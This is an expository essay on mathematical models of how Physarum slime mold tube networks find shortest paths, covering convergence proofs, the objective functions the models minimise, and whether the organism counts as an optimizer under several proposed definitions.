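Bonifaci later published a shorter proof. In 2013, Bonifaci and colleagues also showed that a simulation, which moves forward in small steps instead of continuously, gets within any chosen percentage of the shortest length, and they gave an upper limit on the number of steps. Halving the permitted error multiplies this limit by eight. The limit also grows with the number of tubes and the length of the longest one, and each step requires recalculating the pressures. The rule is therefore reliable, but this guarantee doesn't make it a fast way for a computer to find routes.

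No living tissue follows an equation exactly, so it matters whether the result still holds under small departures. *Convergence of the Non-Uniform Physarum Dynamics* (Karrenbauer, Kolev and Mehlhorn, 2020) analyzes a model in which some tubes react faster than others. If each tube's reaction speed is constant and positive, the network still converges to the shortest path. If the speeds vary more freely within positive limits, the paper's theorem guarantees only that the network settles, possibly on a longer route.

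The same result also explains how light can affect which path the tubes settle on. Suppose a tube in the light decays a times as fast as one in the dark, so that dD/dt = |Q| − aD. Dividing by D shows that the tube stops changing when the pressure drop along it equals aL instead of L, so it behaves like a tube in the dark that is a times as long. The risk ratio in the light experiment was 2.1. If tubes decayed 2.1 times as fast in the light, the network would settle on the path of least total risk, even though no tube has information about the risk elsewhere.

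These results are all theorems about equations. *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics* (2020) says that such equations capture "at best" parts of the organism's behavior. The theorems also guarantee success, which real plasmodia do not always achieve.

### Is the search hidden in the pressures?

A skeptic could object that the adaptation rule looks local only because a global calculation supplies each tube's flow before any tube changes. To find the pressures, a simulation solves equations that include every tube in the network. *Convergence Properties for the Physarum Solver* (Ito, Johansson and colleagues, 2011) makes much the same point about a variant in which tubes respond to flow in one direction only. According to the paper, the rule needs only local information if the environment provides the flows, and calculating those flows takes up most of the method's computation.

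The way the liquid flows strengthens the objection. By Thomson's principle, the liquid divides among the tubes in the way that loses the least energy to friction. The flow at every moment is therefore already the solution to an optimization problem, before the tubes begin to adapt.

Minimizing energy loss is a different problem from finding the shortest path. In the two-tube example, a tube's resistance is L/D, so the resistances start at 2 and 4. The energy lost in a tube is its resistance times the square of its flow. Sending everything through the short tube would lose 2 units of energy, while the actual split of 2/3 and 1/3 loses only 1.33, so the flow that wastes the least energy uses both tubes. The initial pressures alone don't give the shortest path, because the long tube drops out only as the flows repeatedly change the conductivities, which then change the flows.

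The pressures can also be found without a central calculation. Because liquid can't pile up at a junction, the junction's pressure must be an average of its neighbors' pressures, with more weight on neighbors connected by short or wide tubes. The entrance's pressure is slightly higher than this average because liquid enters there. Each junction can therefore start with any pressure and repeatedly replace it with the weighted average of its neighbors' latest pressures, plus the extra amount at the entrance.

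For example, suppose three identical tubes with D/L = 1 connect four junctions in a row. One unit of liquid enters at the first junction and leaves at the last, where the pressure is held at zero. The correct pressures are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If all four start at zero, the first round of averaging gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. The second gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the third gives 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. After 31 rounds, the first pressure is within 1% of the correct value. No junction uses information from beyond its immediate neighbors, but a change at one end reaches the other after a few rounds.

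*Pooling or Sampling* (2018) proves that this kind of averaging, known as Jacobi's method, converges to the right pressures. It also describes a cruder alternative in which tokens move at random from junction to junction, and each junction estimates its pressure by counting the tokens there.

In *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks*, wandering particles strengthen the links they use and converge on the shortest path. The links must respond to net flow, meaning the traffic in one direction minus the traffic in the other. If every crossing strengthened a link, particles going around in circles would reinforce their own loop.

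The flow model makes the demanding assumption that the pressures settle completely before any tube changes width. A network that relied on rounds of averaging would need many rounds for each small change in width. Liquid doesn't need these rounds because a change in pressure spreads through it physically, without any calculation.

### Pressure in real networks

In *Vein fate determined by flow-based but time-delayed integration of network architecture*, Marbach, Ziethen and colleagues (2023) tested how flow affects tube width in living plasmodia. They filmed entire networks, each with more than 10,000 tube segments, and compared changes in width with changes in shear rate, a measure of how strongly the flow drags on the wall. Where the two were clearly related, shear rate usually changed first, by about two minutes on average. The tubes took roughly 10 to 100 minutes to adapt. This supports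 the idea that flow controls width, and the gap between the two times fits the assumption that widths change slowly.

However, a tube's shear rate at a given moment did not determine what happened to it. Some tubes with similar widths and shear rates developed in opposite ways, and some small tubes vanished despite high shear. Comparing a tube's resistance with the combined resistance of all the routes around it predicted the outcome better. If liquid could get from one end of the tube to the other more easily through the rest of the network, the tube tended to disappear. In the two-tube example, the long tube starts with a resistance of 4, and the only route around it has a resistance of 2. For the short tube, these numbers are reversed.

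Marbach and colleagues had to calculate this ratio from a map of the whole network, but the rest of the network affects a tube only through the liquid. This effect can be large. When one tube vanished, the ratio changed for its neighbors, and some that had been stable then vanished too. In one region, a chain of such losses removed all the tubes in less than 15 minutes.

This is good evidence that the shape of the whole network influences each tube, but it doesn't confirm the linear rule. The researchers' model uses a different growth law with a delay. For whole networks, they also calculated the flows from the observed contractions instead of measuring them directly, and this calculation assumes that liquid is conserved at every junction.

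### What "no central representation" means

Tero and colleagues conclude that the organism does not need a "central processing unit". That seems right for their model, but the parts of the network can still have global information. The pressure at a junction can depend on every tube, and a blockage in one place can change the flow far away.

Pressure in the network does correspond to route length. Once the network has settled, the pressure at each junction on the shortest path equals the remaining distance to the exit, so measuring the pressure at the entrance would give the length of the whole path. With parallel tubes, the pressure difference across them equals their average length throughout the process, and tubes shorter than this average grow while longer ones shrink.

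No part of the network stores the alternative paths. A tube of length 1 with a pressure difference of 4/3 across it grows by a third of its conductivity per unit of time. That pressure difference could arise if the tube has a conductivity of 1/2 and the competing tube is twice as long with the same conductivity, or if the tube has a conductivity of 2/3 and the competing tube is four times as long with a conductivity of 1/3. The pressure difference is therefore not enough to determine which tube is competing or how long it is.

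A method can rely on local communication and still search explicitly. Some computer networks find routes with the Bellman–Ford method, in which each junction stores an estimate of its distance to the destination. To update this estimate, the junction adds the length of each of its links to the estimate of the neighbor at the other end, and keeps the smallest result. This is explicit search on a small scale, because the junction scores several options and selects the best. Junctions in the flow model also communicate only with their neighbors, but each one just averages the pressures around it. The long routes disappear because their tubes receive too little liquid to maintain them.

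## What is the slime mold minimizing if it represents no objective?

The rule dD/dt = |Q| − D is simple, but Bonifaci and colleagues needed simulations and guesswork to find their Lyapunov function for it. That function depends on the bottleneck of the whole network, which can't be measured at any single tube. In *Two Results on Slime Mold Computations* (2017), Becker, Bonifaci and colleagues call finding such a function for a given system an "art".

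The model has an objective in the sense that a quantity decreases as the network changes. Researchers discovered this mathematical property by studying the model from outside, and they have found more than one quantity that decreases.

### Many quantities fall at once

For parallel tubes, Bonifaci and colleagues list six expressions that all fall until the network settles. Two of them turn out to be equal, which leaves five. For tubes of lengths 1 and 2 that both start with a conductivity of 0.5, the values are:

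| Quantity | Time 0 | Time 5 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conductivity outside the shortest tube | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Average length, weighted by conductivity | 1.500 | 1.056 | 1.005 |
| Average length, weighted by flow | 1.333 | 1.029 | 1.002 |
| Pressure difference × total of length times conductivity | 2.000 | 1.087 | 1.007 |
| L₂ ln D₂ − L₁ ln D₁ | −0.693 | −5.693 | −10.693 |

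Some of these make strange objectives. An observer must already know which tube is shortest to calculate the share outside it. The logarithmic expression from the two-tube argument falls forever, so it has no minimum.

With three tubes, the quantities can even rank two networks in opposite orders. For example, if the tubes are 2, 3 and 6 meters long, one network might have almost all its conductivity in the 3-meter tube, while another has 60% in the 2-meter tube and almost all the rest in the 6-meter tube. The first network has the shorter average length when tubes are weighted by conductivity (3 meters against 3.6), but the longer one when they are weighted by flow (3 meters against 2.7). Both averages fall from either starting point, so neither network ever turns into the other. Watching the networks change therefore can't show which average is the "real" objective.

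Most of these simple quantities no longer fall steadily in more complicated networks. Becker and colleagues show that the total material, the sum of each tube's length times its conductivity, still falls steadily if the network starts out thick enough, meaning that its bottleneck has a total conductivity of at least 1. A thinner network has to add material before it can settle.

Facca, Cardin and Putti (2018), in *Physarum Dynamics and Optimal Transport for Basis Pursuit*, found a function that falls from any starting point where all conductivities are positive:

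½ Σ LQ²/D + ½ Σ LD.

The first sum is the energy lost to friction, and the second is the material in the tubes. A tube with flow Q contributes least, L|Q|, when D = |Q|. Adding up L|Q| over all the tubes gives the average distance that liquid travels, which is lowest when all of it takes the shortest path. The minimum of the function is therefore the length of that path.

An organism plausibly needs to limit friction and material, so this function is easier to interpret biologically than one that divides by a bottleneck. But there is no mathematical reason to prefer either, since both have their minimum at the shortest path and differ only in the values they assign to the networks along the way. This freedom is common. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, prove that for many systems one can even choose in advance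 how fast such a function falls, at least away from states to which the system keeps returning.

### Problems without tubes

The same rule also solves linear programs that have nothing to do with paths. A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that minimize a weighted sum while satisfying a set of linear equations or inequalities. For example, a company with two warehouses and three shops may have to decide how many crates to send along each of six roads. The weighted sum is the total freight cost, and the equations ensure that each warehouse ships its stock and each shop receives its order. The shortest-path problem is also a linear program. Its weighted sum is the total of length times flow, and its equations ensure that liquid doesn't pile up at a junction.

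Becker and colleagues prove that the slime mold rule solves a wide class of linear programs, in which the amounts can be positive or negative and the cost depends only on their absolute values. The proof requires that no cost is negative and that no change to the amounts keeps the equations true at zero cost. In a road network, the second condition rules out loops with zero total cost.

The slime mold rule can be applied to a small problem without a network, such as minimizing |x| + |y| subject to x + 2y = 2. The answer is x = 0 and y = 1. The rule starts with conductivities D₁ = D₂ = 1 and finds the flow, which is the solution of the equation that minimizes x²/D₁ + y²/D₂. This gives x = 0.4 and y = 0.8. These values become the new conductivities, and the step is repeated. The next solutions are (0.22, 0.89), (0.12, 0.94) and (0.06, 0.97).

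Engineers know this procedure as iteratively reweighted least squares, or IRLS. They use it to reconstruct a signal from a few measurements, because minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to give solutions with many zeros. In *IRLS and Slime Mold* (2016), Straszak and Vishnoi proved that IRLS and the slime mold rule are the same system with different step sizes. At each step, IRLS sets each conductivity equal to the size of its flow, as in the ten-round example with tubes of 2, 3 and 6 meters, while the slime mold rule moves it only part of the way there.

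In IRLS, a number that reaches exactly zero stays there, and from some starting points IRLS never finds the answer. With smaller steps, every conductivity stays above zero, which allowed Straszak and Vishnoi to prove convergence. But their bound on the number of steps is very large, and *Improved Convergence for ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares* (2019) calls the method "highly inefficient" on that basis.

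Facca and colleagues connect the rule to optimal transport, the problem of moving a pile of soil into a set of holes while minimizing the total of weight times distance. The connection has been proved for networks. For a continuous sheet of slime mold, *Towards a stationary Monge-Kantorovich dynamics* (2016) conjectured it based on simulations. Two years later, it was still not known whether the equations for the sheet have a solution for all time.

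The update rule alone doesn't determine what is minimized. The same updates can shorten a path, reduce a freight bill or recover a signal, depending on the equations people supply and the weight they give each variable.

### Steepest descent with an unusual ruler

Gradient descent also lowers a quantity step by step, which raises the question of whether the slime mold rule is a form of it. The clearest answer is for a directed version of the rule, dD/dt = Q − D, in which each tube has a permitted direction, and flow the other way counts as negative and makes the tube shrink. This version is an optimization method inspired by the organism. Becker and colleagues stress that nobody proposed it as a model of the organism itself.

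Straszak and Vishnoi (2015), in *On a Natural Dynamics for Linear Programming*, show that the directed rule does not follow the ordinary gradient of any function. But the steepest direction depends on how distance is measured. They count a small change d in the conductivity D of a tube of length L as a distance of √(L/D) × d. For the same tube, raising the conductivity from 0.01 to 0.02 is then about six times as far as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51.

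With this ruler, the directed rule is exactly steepest descent on the total cost, Σ LD, if the starting conductivities satisfy the flow equations. From other starting points, the rule also moves the conductivities closer to satisfying them.

Straszak and Vishnoi also prove that the network solves a different minimization problem at every moment. Suppose each tube starts with conductivity s, and the starting conductivities satisfy the flow equations. At time t, the conductivities are the ones that minimize

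t Σ LD + Σ L(D ln(D/s) − D)

among all those that satisfy the equations. The second sum is a form of entropy, and it is lowest when every D equals s, so it acts as a penalty for moving away from the start. At time 0 only the penalty counts. As t grows, the cost matters more and more.

In the two-tube example, all the liquid flows in the permitted direction, so the directed and original rules agree. Minimizing this expression at time 2 gives conductivities of 0.772 and 0.228, the same values as following the rule step by step.

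The tubes couldn't evaluate this expression even if they could do the arithmetic, because no tube keeps a record of its starting conductivity or the time. Minimizing it could still be described as a strategy that balances efficiency against caution.

*On the Convergence Time of a Natural Dynamics for Linear Programming* (Bonifaci, 2016) shows that the rule is the continuous form of mirror descent, a standard method in machine learning, when the tubes are parallel and their conductivities add up to 1. The paper leaves open which general method, if any, the rule represents for other linear programs.

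Describing a system's motion as steepest descent is weak evidence that it has a goal, because such a description is nearly always available. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012) proves that if a smooth quantity decreases whenever a system is moving, some way of measuring distance makes the motion steepest descent on that quantity. The theorem applies everywhere except at the points where the system is at rest, as Bílý (2014) explains in *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points*. The result for the directed rule is more informative because both the decreasing quantity and the way of measuring distance are simple.

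### What happens when the growth rule changes

The objective also depends on how strongly tubes respond to flow, which biologists have not measured precisely. Tero and colleagues replaced |Q| in the rule with |Q|^μ, where μ is an exponent, and worked out what happens to two competing tubes. For lengths of 1 and 2, their formulas give these results:

| Exponent μ | What survives | Effect of starting conductivities |
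|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both tubes, with 80% and 20% of the flow | None |
| 0.8 | Both tubes, with 97% and 3% of the flow | None |
| 1 | Only the short tube | None |
| 1.2 | One tube | The long tube wins if it starts with more than 64 times the conductivity |
| 2 | One tube | The long tube wins if it starts with more than 4 times the conductivity |

When the exponent μ is above 1, a tube's growth increases more than proportionally with flow, so a tube with a large enough lead keeps it. The tube with the higher starting value of D^(μ−1)/L^μ survives, where D is the tube's conductivity and L is its length. Each outcome has its own basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to it. The shortest path's basin shrinks as μ rises.

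When two branches are similar in length, the longer one can win without a large lead in starting conductivity. In one simulated maze with an exponent of 1.2, Tero and colleagues gave the shorter branch at one split about half the usual starting conductivity, and the longer branch won. The branches differed in length by only 5%, so by the two-tube formula a lead of about 31% would have been enough. Higher exponents make the model settle faster but find the shorter path less reliably.

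The exponent also affects what the settled network minimizes. *Branching structures emerging from a continuous optimal transport model* (2018) uses the continuous version of the model to derive, for every positive exponent, a candidate for a function that decreases as the network adapts. When the exponent is below 1, this function has a single minimum. In a network of tubes, the corresponding flows minimize the sum of L|Q|^(2−μ).

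With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the flow through a tube nearly triples its contribution to the total being minimized, so spreading the liquid over several tubes lowers the total. With an exponent of 1.5, the same formula would make doubling the flow raise that contribution by only 41%, so the total is lower when all the liquid goes through one tube. Even sending it all through the long tube is a local minimum, because diverting a little to the short tube raises the total at first.

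This sensitivity may come partly from the particular model. *A revised model of fluid transport optimization in Physarum polycephalum* (2016) changes the feedback between flow and tube growth, and proves that parallel tubes then optimize the flow under a much wider range of growth functions.

### Two settings in the Tokyo simulations

The simulated Tokyo networks show the same dependence on a larger scale. At each step, Tero and colleagues picked two food sources at random and pumped an amount of liquid, I₀, into one and out of the other. Tubes grew according to |Q|^γ/(1 + |Q|^γ). The exponent γ acts much like μ when the flow is weak, but growth levels off when the flow is strong.

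With I₀ fixed at 0.2, a low γ left much of the original mesh in place. Raising γ thinned the network until it was close to the minimum spanning tree. With γ fixed at 1.8, raising I₀ from 0.2 to about 7.2 added more and more cross-links to a network that was almost a tree. This shortened trips and improved fault tolerance but increased the network's total length.

More flow preserves more tubes because growth levels off. Once a wide tube is near its maximum, extra flow hardly widens it, and side tubes can receive enough to survive. In their earlier paper, Tero and colleagues modeled two tubes of lengths 1 and 1.1 with an exponent of 3, and found that the tubes could coexist only if the total flow was more than about 2.9 times the flow at which growth reaches half its maximum.

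With γ = 1.15 and I₀ = 0.2, the simulation produced a network very similar to the real railway. With γ = 1.8 and I₀ = 2, the simulated network's fault tolerance relative to length was 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for the railway and the organism's network, and average travel distance was about the same.

No tube in these simulations represents fault tolerance. Tero and colleagues did the explicit search themselves by trying different settings, scoring the resulting networks and picking out the good ones.

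### Does the "Physarum Lagrangian" reveal a goal?

Physicists often derive motion from a principle of least action, under which the actual motion makes a certain total stationary, and often minimal. *Cognition as least action* (Solé and Pla-Mauri, 2025) applies this principle to the slime mold using a function called a Lagrangian, and concludes that the organism's networks are a consequence of least action, "not of explicit computation or sensory awareness".

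The principle of least action determines only how the liquid divides at each moment. This is Thomson's principle again, and it does not by itself select the shortest path. Solé and Pla-Mauri acknowledge that changes in tube width do not follow from least action. They therefore add a separate "free energy", with one term for friction and another for maintaining the tubes, and assume that the conductivities change in a direction that reduces it.

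They can choose both the maintenance cost and each tube's mobility, which is how fast the tube responds to a given slope. In their worked example, growth is proportional to Q² instead of |Q|. The example also appears to contain an algebraic slip, because their choices give a decay term proportional to D², but the printed equation has D. They say other choices lead to the linear rule but omit the details.

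The linear rule fits this scheme. If the free energy is the function from Facca and colleagues and each tube has a mobility of 2D²/(L(|Q| + D)), moving downhill gives dD/dt = |Q| − D exactly. But this mobility comes from dividing the rule by the slope of the free energy, so nobody would think of it without already knowing the rule. A description built this way restates the motion and does not uncover a goal behind it.

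Such a function would be more informative if researchers fixed it in advance and it then correctly predicted behavior under new conditions. The light experiment came close, because it measured risk separately. Solé and Pla-Mauri mostly recover results that the older model already explained, such as the choice between two sides of a ring. Even a successful prediction would show only that the behavior tracks the quantity, not that the organism represents it.

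### Hopfield networks and internet traffic

Other systems also have objectives that none of their parts calculate. In a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, each unit has a value s of +1 or −1. The units update one at a time. A unit takes the sign of its total weighted input as its new value, where w is the weight of the connection between two units. If the weights are the same in both directions and no unit connects to itself, every change of value lowers the energy

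E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

unless the unit's total input is exactly zero. For example, a unit at +1 with a total input of −3 switches to −1, and E falls by 6. The unit has calculated only the −3.

Designers can choose the weights so that certain patterns have low energy. A network that starts from a damaged copy of one of these patterns often restores the original, but it can get stuck in a local minimum that the designers didn't intend.

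If the weight from one unit to another differs from the weight in the other direction, the network may have no energy function. Suppose unit A always copies unit B, while B always takes the opposite value to A. If they take turns updating, they cycle through four states, so no quantity can fall at every step. Having an objective is therefore a real property that some systems with local rules lack, although a system that has one objective usually has many.

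Internet congestion control is closer to the slime mold, because the analysis came after the rules. Computers have to share links without a central planner to assign their sending rates. In a model that Frank Kelly and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, a sender with rate x follows

dx/dt = k(w − xp),

where k and w are positive constants and p is the sum of the congestion signals from the links on its route. Each link's signal depends only on its own traffic. These adjustments steadily raise a total for the whole network: the sum of w ln x over all senders, minus a congestion cost for each link.

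Suppose two links can each carry one unit of traffic. One connection uses both links, and two shorter connections use one link each. If w is the same for every connection and the signals rise sharply only when a link is almost full, the long connection ends up with about 1/3 of a unit and each short one with about 2/3. This division maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the three rates.

Engineers introduced the internet's congestion rules in the 1980s to keep the network from failing under heavy traffic. Researchers later worked out which totals these rules approximately maximize, and found that different versions maximize different totals.

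## Does a slime mold count as an optimizer?

There is not yet an accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers who study what agents are in general. The slime mold is a good test of the proposed definitions because there is little dispute about what it does. It usually ends up with a short route, and no part of it stores an objective. The definitions differ on whether that makes it an optimizer. A bottle cap, a ball in a bowl, a thermostat and a chess engine help show what each definition includes.

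### Is filling the maze a kind of search?

Under the 2019 definition, the case against the slime mold is short. It has no explicit objective and gives no route a score.

The case in favor starts from the maze experiment, in which the plasmodium occupied all four routes before abandoning three. The abstract of *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* describes the shortest tube as "selected from the existing possibilities". *Collective behaviour and swarm intelligence in slime moulds* (Reid and Latty, 2016) goes further, stating that the organism begins with "global knowledge of all paths". On this view, the plasmodium runs a parallel search in which every route is a candidate and the width of the tubes along it is its running score. Reid and Latty doubt that a small plasmodium exploring at random without cues would ever settle on the shortest path, although nobody had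 tested this.

It is generous to say that a slime mold has "knowledge" of a maze because it touches every corridor. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* describes the same kind of pruning as working without "explicit global information". The Towers of Hanoi maze shows why it is a stretch to interpret this pruning as a parallel search over routes. In *Optimisation in a natural system*, Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) built a version of the maze for ants from 64 hexagons, with a little over 200 corridor segments and more than 32,000 routes. A typical segment belongs to thousands of routes, so the width of a slime mold's tube in that segment can't be the score of any one route.

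A search doesn't have to list whole routes, though, as the Bellman–Ford method shows. But its junctions compare options, and the tubes compare nothing.

A better argument for counting the slime mold as an optimizer compares it to gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as search. Filan counts gradient ascent, the same method used to raise a quantity, as optimization because each step improves the objective slightly. The tube rule also improves something at every step, and its directed version is exactly steepest descent on total cost. If steady improvement were enough to count as search, the slime mold model would be searching.

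A slime mold is not an optimizer under the 2019 definition, almost entirely because the definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly. If a programmer gives gradient descent a different loss, the same program lowers that instead. The slime mold's tubes contain no such expression to replace. The answer depends much less on what counts as search.

### A small target and a broad basin

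*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) drops both requirements. It defines an optimizing system as a system that tends to evolve toward one of a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction. The system must also keep moving toward the same targets when disturbed.

Flint wanted one concept that would cover both a computer calculating a square root and a team building a house. A program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent still reaches the answer if someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. Moving billiard balls don't recover in this way. If someone nudges one, they will probably come to rest in a different arrangement.

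The slime mold model clearly counts as an optimizer when there is a single shortest path. Its target is the state in which the tubes on that path have a conductivity of 1 and all others have 0. The basin includes every state in which all conductivities are above zero. If someone widened the wrong tubes a hundredfold halfway through, the network would still settle on the shortest path. But it couldn't return to that path if someone cut one of the path's tubes, because a tube with zero conductivity can't grow back.

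The living organism reaches its target less reliably but is better at repairing broken paths. In *Solving the Towers of Hanoi* (Reid and Beekman, 2013), changing the layout cut each plasmodium's main connecting path, but every one rebuilt a minimal route.

Flint also asks how far we can separate the part of a system that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. We can easily separate a robot from the vase it moves, but we can't divide a tree this way because no part does the growing on behalf of the rest. The slime mold is like the tree. A related property is retargetability, meaning that a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells might make it put the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change would make a ball roll to a different place. A plasmodium gets a new target when someone moves its food, but that is a change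 of centimeters in its surroundings, and nothing inside the organism corresponds to the robot's memory cells.

The definition handles Filan's counterexamples well. It excludes a capped bottle of water because the water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint compares asking whether a liver optimizes its owner's bank balance to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. A person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, but it need not contain one part that does the optimizing. Likewise, a slime mold can find the shortest path without any single tube finding it.

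The main objection is that the definition is too broad. A ball in a bowl qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and returns there after a push. So does a pendulum that friction brings to rest. Flint acknowledges that the concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with an attractor, a set of states that the system approaches from many starting points. Whether a system qualifies can also depend on which target the observer chooses. Flint excludes a satellite because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. But a satellite low enough for air drag to bring it down qualifies if the target is wreckage on the ground.

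*Defining optimization* accepts this result. It calls simple attractors "boring optimization" and treats agents as the more interesting class. Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. A barrier stops a ball rolling on its own, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The slime mold falls between the two, because it can route around a blocked tube but can't plan ahead. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the label less important. Listing the disturbances a system can survive is more informative than calling it an optimizing system.

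### How many bits is a short path worth?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, looks at the result and asks how unlikely it was. Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst. If there are N of them, and k are at least as good as the one that happened, then

optimization power = log₂(N/k) bits.

Each extra bit means a random pick would be half as likely to do so well. Yudkowsky uses this measure because it captures how surprising a result would be if nothing were optimizing, so a high score is strong evidence that something is. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable even for very unlikely results. For example, shuffling letters at random until they formed a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion attempts.

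In the four-route maze, the shortest route scores the maximum of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the second-shortest scores 1. The tubes always took the shorter branch at the unequal split and divided about equally at the other, so they averaged about 1.5 bits. Picking routes at random would average 0.85 bits, because a random pick is sometimes good. One success in this maze therefore proves very little, but together, 14 tubes that each made the right choice between two branches provide 14 bits of evidence.

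The Towers of Hanoi maze is much harder. Reid, Sumpter and Beekman counted 32,768 (2¹⁵) routes from one end to the other, excluding any on which an ant turns straight back. Two routes tie for shortest, one along each outside edge, so finding either one is worth 14 bits. Reid and Latty give 32,678 routes, evidently with two digits swapped, but using their figure would change the result by less than 0.01 bits.

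Finding a minimal path in this maze by chance is thus as improbable as making all 14 of those choices correctly by chance. Most first solutions were not minimal, so they scored lower. A plasmodium whose best route ranked 1,000th would score about 5 bits.

All these figures depend on what we count and how likely we assume each outcome to be. At each split in the small maze, the organism could keep either branch, both or neither, which makes 16 possible layouts. If we count layouts instead of routes, the best result scores 4 bits instead of 2, and every dead end that the organism could have kept adds another bit. Routes also need not be equally likely, since an animal that tossed a coin at every junction would follow routes with few junctions more often than routes with many. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, makes the baseline explicit by assuming a default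 probability distribution over outcomes, but we can't determine which distribution to use from the plasmodium itself.

A ball that comes to rest in the lowest 1% of a bowl's area scores 6.6 bits, more than three times the maximum for the small maze, but Yudkowsky would not conclude that the ball is the better optimizer. Describing something as an optimizer must also improve our predictions, and there must be no better description that leaves optimization out. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it is optimizing for heads. Describing something as an optimizer is most useful when we can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it.

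The ball fails this test because simple mechanics predicts the steps too. The bottle cap also fails, as Filan concedes, because "rigid object" is a simpler description. Filan introduced the liver example to get around this reply.

The slime mold does better on this test. An observer can easily predict which of two very unequal branches will survive, but would struggle to predict which tubes will thin first or which way liquid will flow through a cross-tube. Someone with perfect measurements and a good enough model could predict these steps too, and would then have less use for the word "optimizer". Yudkowsky accepts this and says the test is more about what an observer can work out than about physics.

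The bottle cap was a counterexample to definitions that compare a result with what would happen without the system. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later post by Filan, argues that this test can also exclude real optimizers. Suppose a technician watches the maze, ready to lay a plastic tube along the shortest path if the plasmodium fails. The food would end up connected by the shortest path with or without the plasmodium, so the test doesn't count the plasmodium as an optimizer, even if it succeeds and the technician does nothing.

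The number of bits also doesn't show which method was used. A plasmodium, a route-listing program and a lookup table all score 2 bits for the same path. One reader objected in the comments that climbing a single hill seems less powerful than finding the highest of many peaks, even if both results are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that the measure wasn't meant to describe how hard a problem is for a particular search method.

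### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process and that the 2019 definition includes only one of them. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and move on to another, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets a single run, in which every action affects what it can do next. Demski contrasts a heat-seeking missile, an example of control, with a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back until they found the target.

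Demski separated selection from control for a practical reason. A definition limited to selection reasonably excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without an explicit target. The distinction is informal, and Demski explains it mostly through examples.

The slime mold has features of both. Filling a maze and keeping one route looks like a filter, which Demski considers the most basic kind of selection. But a selection process evaluates each option separately, while a growing tube can start to shrink just because its competitors have changed.

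Every step a plasmodium takes also has real consequences, because it feeds while it reorganizes, and any part it pushes into the light may be damaged. Demski classes the multi-armed bandit problem as control for the same reason, since each pull of a slot machine costs or pays something as well as providing information. The slime mold faced this kind of problem in the feeding experiment with two strips of agar.

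The living slime mold is therefore mostly a controller. When engineers simulate its tubes to plan a road, the process is closer to selection, because they care only about the final network and lose nothing when a simulated tube disappears. Demski ends by wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system more than two kinds of system, and the slime mold example somewhat supports that idea.

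### Treating it as an agent

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) considers how to predict the moves of a chess computer. One could calculate the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or follow its program (the design stance), but the best chess computers of the time were already too complicated for either. An opponent's best hope was to ask which move would be the most rational, given the rules and the aim of winning. This is the intentional stance, in which one treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

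Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defines an intentional system as one for which the intentional strategy, treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, gives many reliable predictions of behavior. We can choose whether to use the strategy, but how well it works is an objective fact. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker as he orders shares. He argues that they would still miss something real if they didn't notice that many other finger movements would have placed the same order.

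We have to learn something new from the strategy. We could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move. The same reasoning rules out the bottle cap and the ball in a bowl.

Dennett counts a thermostat as a very simple believer, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs. He points out that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are barely about temperature. Attributing beliefs and desires even helps slightly in predicting lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. People talk about slime molds in much the same way.

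The strategy works better for *Physarum* than for lightning. If a plasmodium wants food, avoids light and has information about the corridors it occupies, it should take the shorter branch of a maze when the difference in length is clear, and bend its path at the edge of a lit area. It usually does both.

Other predictions fail. For example, the intentional stance predicts that adding a worse third food will not affect the slime mold's choice between the first two, but it does. The stance is a useful rough guide to the organism, though much less complete than it is for a chess engine. Dennett argues that a system has to be quite complex inside before the stance can predict a wide range of its behavior. The slime mold's range is narrow, so we can infer little about its internal workings from the predictions that succeed.

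### Which disagreements matter?

Some of the verdicts below come from the authors of the definitions, and the others follow from applying those definitions.

| | Searches with an explicit objective | Small target, broad basin | Improbable result with no simpler description | Selection or control | Intentional stance helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Neither | No |
| Ball in a bowl | No | Yes, weakly | No | Neither | No |
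| Thermostat | No | Yes, together with the heater and room | Barely | Control | Barely |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Yes | Control, using selection inside | Yes |
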